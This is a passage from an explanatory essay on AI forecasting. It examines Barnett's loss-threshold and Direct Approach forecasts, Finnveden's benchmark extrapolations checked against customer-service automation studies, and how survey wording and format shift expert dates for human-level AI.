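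An average over tokens can also hide the mistakes that readers care about. A model might predict almost every token of a detective story perfectly but be unable to follow the plot. Suppose that once every 500 tokens it meets a word that depends on the plot, such as the murderer's name, and its loss on that word is 5 nats higher than a perfect predictor's. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Its average loss would then be only 0.01 nats a token higher than the perfect predictor's, a difference barely visible on a graph, even though the model would be unfit to write a detective story.

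These results show that Barnett's threshold has little to do with human performance. Matching people's loss is too low a bar, because models that couldn't hold a sensible conversation had already done it. A loss of 0.6 bits is an estimate of what a perfect predictor would achieve, and people are nowhere near it. For conversation and work, the comparison that matters is between the text that models write and the text that people write.

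### The Direct Approach

Barnett (2023) conceded in *A proposed method for forecasting AI* that his earlier method had "hand-waved away some important details". He had treated the floor of the loss in a scaling law as human level. The loss reaches that floor only with infinite compute, so by his own later reasoning no finite model could reach human level.

His replacement, the Direct Approach, starts from an assumption behind Turing's imitation game. If a skilled judge can't tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert. The reverse doesn't hold. A program may play Go superbly in a style that no human would use. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, therefore treat the compute needed to imitate people as an upper bound on the compute needed to match them. The forecast takes five steps:

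1. **Find the excess loss.** The method uses a scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted to over 400 models, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. The last two terms are the excess loss. For Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the published constants give an excess of about 0.25 nats a token.

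2. **Convert it into tokens of evidence.** Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how probable each passage is for people and for the model. The judge starts with even odds and updates them after every token. The excess loss is the average amount of evidence per token, measured as a change in the logarithm of the odds. Odds of 100 to 1 need ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. At 0.25 nats a token, this judge needs about 19 tokens to identify Chinchilla, little more than a sentence. If the excess were only 0.01 nats, the judge would need about 460.

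3. **Allow for human judges.** Real experts miss most of the statistical evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens by a "slowdown factor". With a factor of 53, which is Epoch's median guess, the judge needs about 1,000 tokens for Chinchilla and 24,000 for the model with an excess of 0.01.

4. **Compare the result with the length of a task.** Epoch chose scientific papers, because its researchers thought that software would most likely transform the world by automating science. An average paper has about 5,600 tokens. Chinchilla gives itself away well before the end of one, while the better model would get through four.

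5. **Work out the compute and the date.** By the same scaling law, an excess of 0.01 nats takes about 6 × 10^32 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what Chinchilla used. The forecaster then estimates when developers will be able to afford that much.

This arithmetic is simplified. Barnett and Besiroglu use 90% confidence and allow for the judge sometimes reaching the wrong verdict, but their calculation has the same structure. Under the scaling law, ten times the compute makes a model's text convincing for only about 1.4 times as long, so making it convincing for ten times as long takes around three million times the compute.

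Epoch's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses this compute requirement to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI whose wide deployment would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It combines projections of spending on training, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms. Better algorithms count as extra compute because they let developers reach the same loss with fewer operations. The model runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. In each one, transformative AI arrives in the first year that the available compute exceeds the requirement.

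Epoch lowered the probability that about 10^25 operations would be enough to train transformative AI, since a training run of that size hadn't produced it. It also moved the whole distribution of compute requirements closer to 10^25, because the method gives an upper bound and Epoch wanted a central estimate. For example, a requirement of 10^32 operations becomes 10^30.

### What the model gave and how much it can bear

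*Now THIS is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis' 2024 explanation of the method, reports that the model's estimated probability of transformative AI was 10% by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. The table now on Epoch's page has an earlier median, 2029. The lack of transformative AI by 2025 is very weak evidence against the forecast, since the model's probability for that outcome was 90%.

The dates depend heavily on two inputs that Epoch took from a poll of its own staff. One is the slowdown factor, and the other is how long a convincing text has to be. Convergence Analysis tried other values and got these medians:

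| Change to the inputs | Median date |
|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
| Slowdown between 5 and 100 (originally about 7 to 430) | 2039 |
| Text must convince for ten times as long | 2057 |
| Slowdown between 2 and 5 | 2076 |

The slowdown factor makes transformative AI arrive sooner in the model if people are worse at spotting machine text, even though poor judges don't make anyone's research better. Barnett and Besiroglu chose the factor to represent a trained expert, possibly with tools and unlimited time, and such a judge might be much closer to ideal than the factor's median of 53 implies. They described an experiment to measure the factor, in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it.

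The scaling law is uncertain too. Epoch's researchers tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit and found that the published constants didn't match the data. Convergence Analysis put the corrected constants into another version of Epoch's code, which moved the median forecast from 2054 to 2044. The 2054 median was two decades later than the interactive model's, apparently because the two versions used different guesses for the same inputs.

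*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports the model's results using forecasts from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. With inputs from superforecasters, who have exceptional records of accuracy, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. For the tournament's AI experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. The forecasters evidently didn't accept that enough compute would produce transformative AI in the way the model assumes, though they could have been wrong.

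Epoch's researchers didn't fully accept it either. Besiroglu has said they tend to expect slower progress than the model implies, and the model's page has a warning not to take its output as the authors' overall view. Barnett thought the most likely outcome was that the approach would prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he thought existing models were probably worse.

Barnett's replies to readers contain the main reasons for expecting delay. His method is meant to predict when models will be able to reason reliably over long texts, but science also requires experiments, and one reader pointed out that laboratories spend so much on equipment because reading isn't enough. Barnett assumed that transformative AI would follow directly from good artificial reasoners, but called this assumption questionable. He also had a scaling law only for general internet text, not for scientific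 text. Another reader worried that training on other material could keep lowering a model's average loss without making it better at science.

The mathematics also has a gap, because Barnett and Besiroglu's derivation distinguishes two rates at which evidence builds up, and a scaling law supplies only one of them. That rate, the excess loss, applies when the judge is reading text by people. When the text comes from the model, the rate depends on how unlikely a person would be to write the same words. A model that writes one absurd sentence every few pages could have a tiny excess loss and still be identified as soon as the judge reaches that sentence.

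Even so, the Direct Approach improves on the 2021 essay. People predict tokens badly, but this doesn't affect the method because the judge compares finished texts. Researchers can measure its weakest input, and they can test the method on games such as chess, where they know how much compute mastery took. Sempere, a forecaster who reviewed it for Epoch, called it elegant, which seems fair. But its inputs come from a staff poll, so it doesn't justify much confidence in 2033 over 2057.

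### Feedback, task training and the mid-2020s date

Both methods treat a language model as an imitator of existing text, and Barnett identified the main problem with this in 2021. If someone types "The following is a proof that P = NP" (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics), a good predictor will probably continue with a crank's proof, because that is what usually follows such a sentence. He expected users would need to become experts at writing prompts to get reliable results.

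Developers dealt with much of this through post-training. Feedback from people teaches a model to give a helpful reply instead of the most likely continuation, and rewards for correct results can teach it methods that are rare in its training text. Neither kind of training aims to lower the model's loss on web pages, and either can raise it, because the model learns to favour a helpful assistant's replies over the full variety of what people write. After post-training, a model's perplexity on the Penn Treebank is therefore a poor measure of how useful it is.

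Task training also loosens the bound in the Direct Approach. Barnett and Besiroglu allowed for ways of automating good reasoning that take less compute than imitating people over long texts, and rewarding correct results is an obvious candidate. Next-token prediction can still help models learn to reason. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* cites theoretical arguments that some many-step tasks can't be learned from questions and answers alone but can be when the training text includes the intermediate steps.

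The mid-2020s was a good forecast for when human-like conversation would arrive. Barnett's mean of December 2024 fell three months before Jones and Bergen first circulated their experiment, in which interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over real people as the human more often than not. He published when a human-level model still seemed remote, and he was right that better text prediction would bring much better conversation. Pre-training supplied most of the vocabulary, knowledge and grammar that later training built on.

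But his reason for the particular date was unsound. His calculation required the loss to reach 0.6 bits a character, and nothing about human conversation depends on that number. A threshold of 0.8 would have put the Penn Treebank date in 2020, and counting characters instead of words put it in 2034. The mean was right because it averaged some dates that were much too early with others that were probably too late.

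Barnett deserves credit for taking the trend in loss seriously, but much less for his estimate of where it reaches human level. A forecaster can use the trend without deciding which loss counts as human-level, as Lukas Finnveden did when he used loss to predict benchmark scores.

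## An extrapolation from GPT-3's benchmark scores to useful jobs

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Finnveden used the scores of GPT-3 and its smaller versions to predict how benchmark results would improve as models grew. He then judged which jobs a model with nearly perfect scores could do. His curves have since been tested against later models, and his judgement about jobs can be tested against customer service, one of the jobs he named.

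### Fitting the curves

OpenAI had published scores for eight models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3. The tests fell into eleven categories, such as translation, factual questions, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to. OpenAI tested the models "few-shot", which means the prompt included some worked examples but the models had no extra training for the task.

Raw accuracy isn't comparable across tests, because a model that guesses gets 25% on four-choice questions and almost nothing on arithmetic. Finnveden therefore rescaled every result:

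adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (maximum − chance)

If chance is 25% and the maximum is 95%, an accuracy of 60% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. He set the maximum about 5% above human performance where OpenAI had reported it, and guessed a maximum for translation.

Finnveden plotted these scores against the logarithm of the loss rather than against model size. OpenAI trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient for the small ones, which made them unusually good for their size. A plot against size would therefore understate how much scores improve with model size when developers train models efficiently. Plotting against loss assumes that two models with the same loss will do about equally well on benchmarks, whether they reached it through size or extra data.

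Most categories improved at similar rates, and their trends looked fairly straight on this plot. Finnveden extended the trends with both straight lines and S-curves. An S-curve starts near chance, steepens as the model learns useful rules of thumb, and flattens as it approaches the maximum. His data were too noisy to show where the flattening would begin, so he put the turning point at 50%.

The choice of curve matters most when scores are close to 100%. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times more compute to go from 50% to 90%. Going from 90% to 99% would then take about 5 times more compute on a straight line, but about 1,900 times more on an S-curve of this kind.

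Finnveden preferred the S-curve as a median guess because he expected progress to slow before 90%. He thought the curve was more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, since the trend in scores looked straight so far and might stay straight up to 80% or 90%. He called this speculation.

Three categories broke the pattern. In arithmetic and in letter scrambling, where the model rearranges jumbled letters, performance stayed flat across the small models, then rose very fast across the larger ones. Finnveden thought these were narrow tasks that become easy once a model learns the trick, so he didn't expect broad skills to jump in the same way.

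The third was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a statement is consistent with a short passage. Its creators trained a model on the existing questions, paid people to write new ones that fooled it, and repeated this over three rounds. Even the full-size GPT-3 had barely begun to improve on it. Finnveden did not draw straight lines for any of these three categories, and he did not draw an S-curve for ANLI either.

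### What near-maximum scores would cost

Finnveden used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate the compute needed to reach a given loss. These laws contradict each other if extended far enough. Training a model with N weights on D tokens for one pass takes about 6ND operations. Beyond roughly a trillion weights, the law for compute-efficient training predicts that a model can reach a given loss with less compute than one pass over the data it needs would take. Finnveden assumed that models above this size would make exactly one pass, which gives a higher compute requirement.

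He estimated that near-maximum scores would take at least 1,000 times more compute. He thought a 100-fold increase would probably not be enough, a 10,000-fold increase might be, and an increase of 100,000 to a million times more likely than not would be.

| Assumptions | Training cost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times more compute, at 2020 prices | about $1 billion |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more compute, at 2020 prices | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
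| The same, adjusted for better algorithms and possible data shortages | $10 billion to $100 billion |
| The same, after 5 to 10 years of cheaper hardware | $1 billion to $10 billion |

The last two adjustments cut the cost by a factor of 100 without changing the benchmark curves. The dollar forecast therefore depends as much on guesses about algorithms and chips as on GPT-3's scores.

Finnveden also considered whether developers would run out of text. He estimated that Common Crawl, the largest public collection, held a little over a trillion tokens. He thought developers could reach at least ten times that amount by adding books, lower-quality web pages or private email.

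He also marked the point at which running the model would cost a cent for each word read or written, about what an employer pays someone on $10 an hour who handles 15 words a minute. At that price, it would be hard to find small jobs for a model that was worse than people at everything. He expected the cost to stay below a cent if progress in hardware and algorithms made running a model at least ten times cheaper.

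### General intelligence or particular jobs

Finnveden considered whether a near-maximum score would indicate that the model was approaching general human-level intelligence or that it was good enough for particular jobs.

He was cautious about general intelligence. Researchers often find that a model has solved a benchmark by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions, so a model trained specifically for one benchmark wouldn't have impressed him very much. He would have been much more impressed by a single model that did well on almost all the benchmarks after seeing at most 100 examples from each. But the benchmarks barely covered long-term planning, understanding particular people or having new scientific ideas, and he expected that a model that beat them all would still be much worse than humans at many important tasks.

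To connect these short tests with longer tasks, he borrowed the idea of horizon length from a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. A task's effective horizon length is the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. For next-token prediction this is one token, which takes a person about a quarter of a second to process. For a task such as learning how to learn a new skill, it may take days to see whether a strategy is working. (METR's time horizon is something else, the length of task that a finished model can complete.)

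Cotra's model assumes that matching people on long-horizon tasks takes about as many weights as matching them on short ones, but much more training. With a horizon of 1,000 tokens, or about four minutes, each training example needs 1,000 times as much compute as with a horizon of one token. If the assumption is right, a forecaster could use the model size at which benchmark scores become near-perfect to estimate roughly how many weights a model needs for tasks of any length, and then calculate the training compute.

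Finnveden's projection for near-maximum scores was close to Cotra's median for the number of weights, which he took as some evidence for her median. This evidence was weak, since her 80% range ran from 3 × 10^11 to 10^18 weights and most plausible answers would have fallen inside it. He was also unsure whether horizon length was a coherent quantity.

He was more confident about particular jobs and took three examples from Cotra:

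- Customer service and telemarketing, where each exchange is brief but customers phrase the same request in many ways.
- Personal assistance, such as scheduling meetings, booking restaurants and sending routine emails.
- Research assistance, such as copy-editing, finding citations, summarising papers and writing routine code.

Some benchmarks directly test parts of these jobs, such as interpreting ambiguous wording, recalling facts, or searching a text and noticing when the answer isn't there. Finnveden thought a model with near-maximum scores would be more than good enough to automate the three kinds of work, though the rollout could take years. A model of GPT-3's size might already be able to do some of the tasks if engineers put in enough effort. He didn't expect such a model to automate most of the economy.

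The forecast depends mainly on how reliable the model has to be. Finnveden thought an error rate between 0.1% and 1% would be fine for these jobs. At that rate, someone who ordered a cheap item every day would get the wrong one about once a year. He also guessed that 90% accuracy on tests selected for their difficulty would correspond to at least 99% accuracy in ordinary exchanges.

This guess is doubtful because, besides writing the right text, a support agent has to look up the order, apply the refund policy and make the change in the company's software, and any of these steps can fail. Matching the human score on a benchmark also doesn't prove that a model is reliable, because people often disagree about ambiguous questions and their score may be low.

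### How well the curves held up

Finnveden checked his curves against PaLM's results in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022). PaLM was a Google model with 540 billion weights, about three times as many as GPT-3. PaLM's average score fell right on the trend. The model did better than predicted on SuperGLUE, a standard set of eight language tests, and worse on factual questions, pronouns and passages with a missing ending. It also made large gains on ANLI.

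Finnveden didn't rely much on the average, because he had no strong reason for weighting every category equally. Google hadn't reported PaLM's loss on the same text, so he had to infer it from the model's size and training data. He also expected two years of better algorithms to have put PaLM above the trend, so its result on the trend was slightly disappointing.

By then DeepMind had published the Chinchilla scaling law, which showed that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. Better-balanced training achieves more with the same compute, so benchmark scores should rise sooner. But Cotra's method starts from the number of weights, and each weight now needed more training data, which pushed its forecast later. When Finnveden changed the inputs in his copy of her model, the median compute requirement rose about 300-fold.

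In May 2023 he added PaLM 2 and GPT-4 in the last post of his *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* series, using the Chinchilla scaling law for the horizontal axis. PaLM 2 followed much the same pattern as PaLM, although its position on the graph relied on leaked figures for its size and training data. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks he tracked. GPT-4 beat the trend on school science questions, matched it on everyday common sense, and fell below it on working out what pronouns refer to and on reading questions that involve arithmetic. Its average was on trend, or perhaps a little below after accounting for better algorithms.

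This is a good result for a forecast made from eight models. It supports the idea that average scores follow loss, but it doesn't test his step from scores to jobs.

A larger study, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), used 36 model sizes from 11 families, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. It fitted S-curves to the weaker models' scores and tested the predictions on stronger models that had been held back. The average error was 6 percentage points for models with ten times more compute, and it grew with further extrapolation.

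A six-point forecasting error can matter a lot to a business. If the forecast is 80%, actual scores of 74% and 86% are both typical misses, and a model that scores 74% makes nearly twice as many mistakes as one that scores 86%.

Single tasks were harder to predict than averages. Predictions for more than half of the tasks had errors below 10%, but a minority were far off, especially for multiple-choice tasks. The method also needs a model that has already made some progress, since it is hard to predict when a steep rise will start from scores close to chance. Employers usually care about a few specific tasks, so forecasts of averages are less useful to them.

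Epoch AI projected that models would reach human level on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, at around 6 × 10^25 operations, with about a 90% chance by 5 × 10^26. At the prices Finnveden used in 2020, that much compute would cost roughly $250 million to $2 billion. Both figures are near the bottom of his range, but a human-level score of 80% on BIG-Bench is an easier target than near-maximum scores on his tests.

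### Customer service

The first large workplace test began at about the time Finnveden was writing. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a business-software company that gave its support agents an assistant built on an OpenAI GPT model, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant read each customer chat and suggested replies and technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

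The data covered 5,172 agents and 3 million chats. Training places and licences were limited, so agents got the assistant at different times. This let the economists compare the change in an agent's output with the change among colleagues who didn't have the assistant yet. The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because managers chose who got the assistant first.

With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. At that rate, a company could handle the same chats with about 13% fewer working hours. The least experienced and least skilled agents improved by about 30%, and agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with over six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

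When software outages made the assistant unavailable, agents who had used it still did better than they had before it was introduced, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions. The gains were also largest for relatively rare problems.

A newer study, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had a stronger design and found smaller effects. The researchers worked with the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which randomly gave about half of 5,940 new support agents an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of each chat. Access to it cut the time needed to identify the problem by 8.2% but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. The share of dissatisfied ratings fell by 1.2 percentage points from 35%.

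Customers were no less likely to return with the same problem within three days, and 38% did. With the assistant, agents whose earlier ratings were in the top fifth received lower ratings and had more repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted these agents' routine of switching between several chats.

The two effects on speed differ partly because the work differs. The software company's chats took about 40 minutes and the assistant helped throughout, while Alibaba's took under eight minutes and the assistant helped only at the start. Alibaba's agents also used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of chats.

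A person sent every reply in both studies, so neither measured automation. At Alibaba, customers reached a human only after a chatbot had failed to solve their problem. That trial covers the work left over after some automation, and we can't tell from it how many conversations software could handle alone.

The best recent evidence on full automation comes from surveys and individual companies. In an October 2025 survey of 321 customer-service leaders by the research firm Gartner, 20% had cut staff because of AI, according to IT-Online's *Customer service jobs lost to AI are coming back* (2026). Most had kept the same number of staff while serving more customers. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the figure was 21% in a later Gartner survey of 275 leaders. Organisations that made cuts had reduced their workforce by an average of 16.7%. If the others cut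 nobody because of AI, the average reduction across all the organisations is only about 3.5%.

Headcount is an imperfect measure of automation. A company that automates half its conversations can keep all its staff if it gets twice as many enquiries. It can also shrink without firing anyone, because about 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year, according to the industry estimates that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Still, if companies had automated most of the job, it would be surprising for four in five leaders to report no cuts.

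Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its chatbot was doing as much work as hundreds of human agents, but its chief executive later admitted that the company's cost-cutting had gone too far. Klarna began recruiting human agents again in 2025 and kept the AI for routine enquiries, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*.

The research firm Forrester expects a similar division of work across industries. Its analyst Kate Leggett says in TechTarget's *World leaders confront AI layoffs; more in store for contact centers* that AI is replacing jobs that mostly involve simple questions such as "Where's my order?", while manufacturers and utilities have harder cases and less pressure to cut staff. Price may also slow automation. Gartner forecasts that generative AI will cost over $3 per solved problem by 2030, which could be more than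 some outsourced agents cost, according to TechTarget's *AI should remove friction, not agents, from contact centers*.

Finnveden was right that customer service would be among the first jobs to change. Software now handles many routine enquiries, but the evidence doesn't show that it can replace most support agents. This doesn't refute him, because he gave no date or share of jobs and allowed years for the rollout, but it suggests he underestimated how much of the job happens outside the conversation. For personal and research assistance, tests built from paid work are more informative than these surveys.

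### The benchmark gap

In October 2022 a Manifold user created *Benchmark Gap #1*, a small market on the gap between test scores and real ability. Participants estimated how many years would pass between a language model reaching expert human performance on all the major language benchmarks of the time and an AI having human-level language skills. In an April 2025 copy of the market, the mean guess was 4.3 years.

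The question's standard is written communication about as good as most people's, which doesn't require passing a Turing test. Its example tasks include several that current models can clearly do, such as writing emails, answering basic factual questions, keeping up a pleasant conversation and producing a passing undergraduate essay. Current models can also fill in forms, schedule appointments and draft a literature review, though a strict judge would check how often they make mistakes. Each skill also has to work in the ten most used languages on the internet, which makes the standard harder to meet.

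Fiction is the biggest obstacle. The model must be able to write long works in any genre, and they must do as well with critics and buyers as human fiction does, after allowing for bias against AI. They must also move the person who wrote the question. One commenter objected that no human can write well in every genre, and the question's author replied that the AI didn't have to match humans exactly. A model could do almost all the written work in an office and still fall short because its novels don't sell as well as human ones. A fair judge today would probably count most of the criteria as met but leave the question open.

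It is also hard to date the start of the 4.3 years. One model has to reach expert level on every listed benchmark, but developers often stop reporting older tests when they release new models, so a model might meet the condition without anyone proving it. Models may also have gained some of the listed skills before reaching expert level on the last benchmark, which would make the gap for those skills negative.

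Related Manifold questions are about specific jobs rather than broad skills. In the same April 2025 copy, traders gave a 73% chance that companies would be using "entry level" AI programmers within two years of a model reaching superhuman performance on a competitive programming benchmark. They gave 67% to a similar question about data analysts, where the period starts when one model scores at least 95% on three sets of mathematics and science problems. Employers can tell whether they use such systems, but someone still has to decide what counts as an entry-level programmer.

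## How the wording of a question moves the forecast date

"Human-level AI" needs a definition, and the choice of definition can change the forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, AI researchers gave dates 69 years apart for two descriptions of human-level AI that mean nearly the same thing. AI Impacts gives many of its questions to randomly chosen groups of respondents, which helps to separate the effect of the wording from the respondents' opinions.

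### Who answered, and how AI Impacts combined the answers

AI Impacts has run the survey four times. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The 2022 round had 738 respondents. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts drew on six conferences and journals, offered participants $50 and got 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The respondents know AI research but, as far as Grace and colleagues are aware, have no unusual skill at forecasting.

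Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The survey's "50% date" is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

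The year in which a survey's average forecast reaches 50% may not be one that any respondent would choose. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, their average reaches 50% in 2040, though neither considers that year an even bet. Respondents who think the event will never happen also push the date back. If they make up a fifth of the sample, the others must reach an average of 62.5% before the whole group reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting curves to the answers and combining them both take judgement, so two analysts could get different dates from the same survey.

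The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities had a large effect. For the same definition of human-level AI, people who named years for given probabilities reached 50% after 17 years (2040), while people who gave probabilities for given years reached it after 34 (2057). Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get the published date of 2047.

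### Every task against every occupation

In these surveys, "high-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. In both cases, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what would be adopted, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage. The 2023 survey's forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

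Forecasts made in 2016, 2022 and 2023 put full automation of labour more than 60 years after the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task this well could also do every job. Full automation of labour should, if anything, come first, because some tasks belong to no job.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why researchers gave later dates for occupations than for tasks, but they suggest several causes. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so researchers who feared a disaster might have given later dates for occupations. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the dates by which researchers saw a 10% chance also differ, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. Many researchers would have had to expect science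 to break down almost immediately to produce a ten-year gap that early.

The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before dating the automation of all occupations, respondents dated it for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which drew their attention to the slowest occupations, and these determine the date for all of them. The date for all tasks also depends on the slowest task, but no earlier question had prompted respondents to think of one. Only an experiment without the warm-up questions could show how much this matters.

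Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations and computer work when they thought about tasks. The occupations they expected to be automated last count somewhat against this. The largest group, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical work, followed by science with 77 and health care with 56. Some respondents may also have taken "automation" to mean that machines had actually replaced the workers, despite the instructions.

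Part of the gap between the dates arises because the average curve for occupations rises slowly, from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, lowering everyone's probabilities by five points delays the 50% date by roughly ten years. A moderate difference in how likely people think something is can therefore look like a large difference in when they expect it. In forecasts made a year earlier, the 50% date was 2164.

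Many respondents may have had no settled opinion. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares the two questions to a 2010 poll in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". He thinks people without a firm view make one up on the spot, influenced by the wording. Many of these researchers worked on computer vision or robot arms and might never have considered when human-level AI would arrive.

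News coverage usually gives only the earlier date. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* acknowledges that its headline forecast of 2059 was biased because it left out the answers about full automation, which gave a much later date for almost the same event.

Real differences in a definition sometimes move the forecast date surprisingly little. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which respondents forecast when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is much easier than doing every task, but the 50% date was 2060, only a year earlier than the 2061 date from the 2016 survey. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports what four groups of experts said in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical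 person. Their 50% date was between 2040 and 2050. The three surveys asked different people in different years, so we can't isolate the effect of the definitions. But the answers look more like general impressions of "human-level AI" than calculations from each definition.

### The move from 2061 to 2042

AI Impacts kept its definition of high-level machine intelligence the same in every round, so the changes over time are more informative. The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2060 in 2022 (corrected from the published 2059), and 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest round, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the new 50% dates as 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. The gap between them had narrowed to 56 years,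 and AI Impacts still couldn't explain it.

AI Impacts' respondents originally put human-level AI 45 years away, in 2061, but by the end of 2024 they put it 18 years away. If the distance had stayed at 45 years, their date would have slipped to 2069, so their forecasts don't fit the old joke that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. The shift seems to be a real change of mind rather than a result of surveying more conferences in 2023 and 2024, because in 2023 researchers from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest.

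The answers behind the 2042 date were already 21 months old when they were published. Portfolio adds that only about 10% of the people contacted replied, and that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses.

Under a looser definition, some researchers think human-level AI already exists. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The poll was small, and its respondents had seen almost two more years of progress than those who gave 2042, but this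 definition is also much easier to meet than one that requires every task, including physical ones.

### Scoring the narrow milestones of 2016

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and many of those dates have now passed. Alexander graded all of them in June 2023. These are the results for the main language milestones, with the dates that researchers gave when AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022:

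| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Grade in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 | Met in 2022 |
| Provide telephone banking as well as a human | 2022 | 2027 | Not met |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | Not met |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Met in 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | Met in 2022 |
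| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | Met in 2022 |
| Transcribe speech in many accents as well as a human | 2026 | 2027 | Unclear |
| Read a text aloud indistinguishably from a human | 2026 | 2027 | Not met |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | Not met |

Over all 32 milestones, Alexander counted six forecasts from 2016 that were too early and six that were too late. This impressed him until he graded the 2022 panel. Nine milestones came earlier than that panel expected, including some that had already happened when it was surveyed. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the panel predicted this for 2027. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and met five milestones that the panel had put four to ten years away.

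Alexander suspects that the success in 2016 was partly luck. He thinks researchers in both years put tasks that sounded moderately hard about five to ten years away. That happened to be right in 2016, but by 2022 many of those tasks were months away or already done. The typical forecast date moved three years later between the surveys. It would have moved six years if researchers had again put tasks the same number of years away, and not at all if they had kept their original dates.

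The grades are open to dispute, and Alexander calls them subjective. One of his tables lists speech transcription as done in 2022, while the other two list it as not yet done. The full wording of the factual-questions milestone required a system to find its answers on the internet, which ChatGPT couldn't do at launch, so a strict judge would date that milestone later.

Alexander dated each milestone by when somebody achieved it, but AI Impacts had asked when it would become feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A task can meet this condition long before anyone does it, so some forecasts that look too early may not have been.

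The telephone banking milestone covers one-off requests, such as ordering a replacement card or explaining the bank's website, and requires that the system annoy customers no more than human operators do. Companies that automate customer service still keep people for the harder cases, so the forecast of 2022 was probably too early. But we can't infer what a leading laboratory could build in a year from how slowly banks automate.

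The translation question is easier to settle. The standard is a person fluent in both languages but untrained as a translator, working on most types of text in most popular languages. Current language models probably meet it, and the best models of 2023 arguably did too. The forecast was at worst a few years early.

### Two Metaculus questions on general AI

Metaculus avoids the vagueness of "every task" by listing tests. Its question on "weakly general AI" requires one system to do four things:

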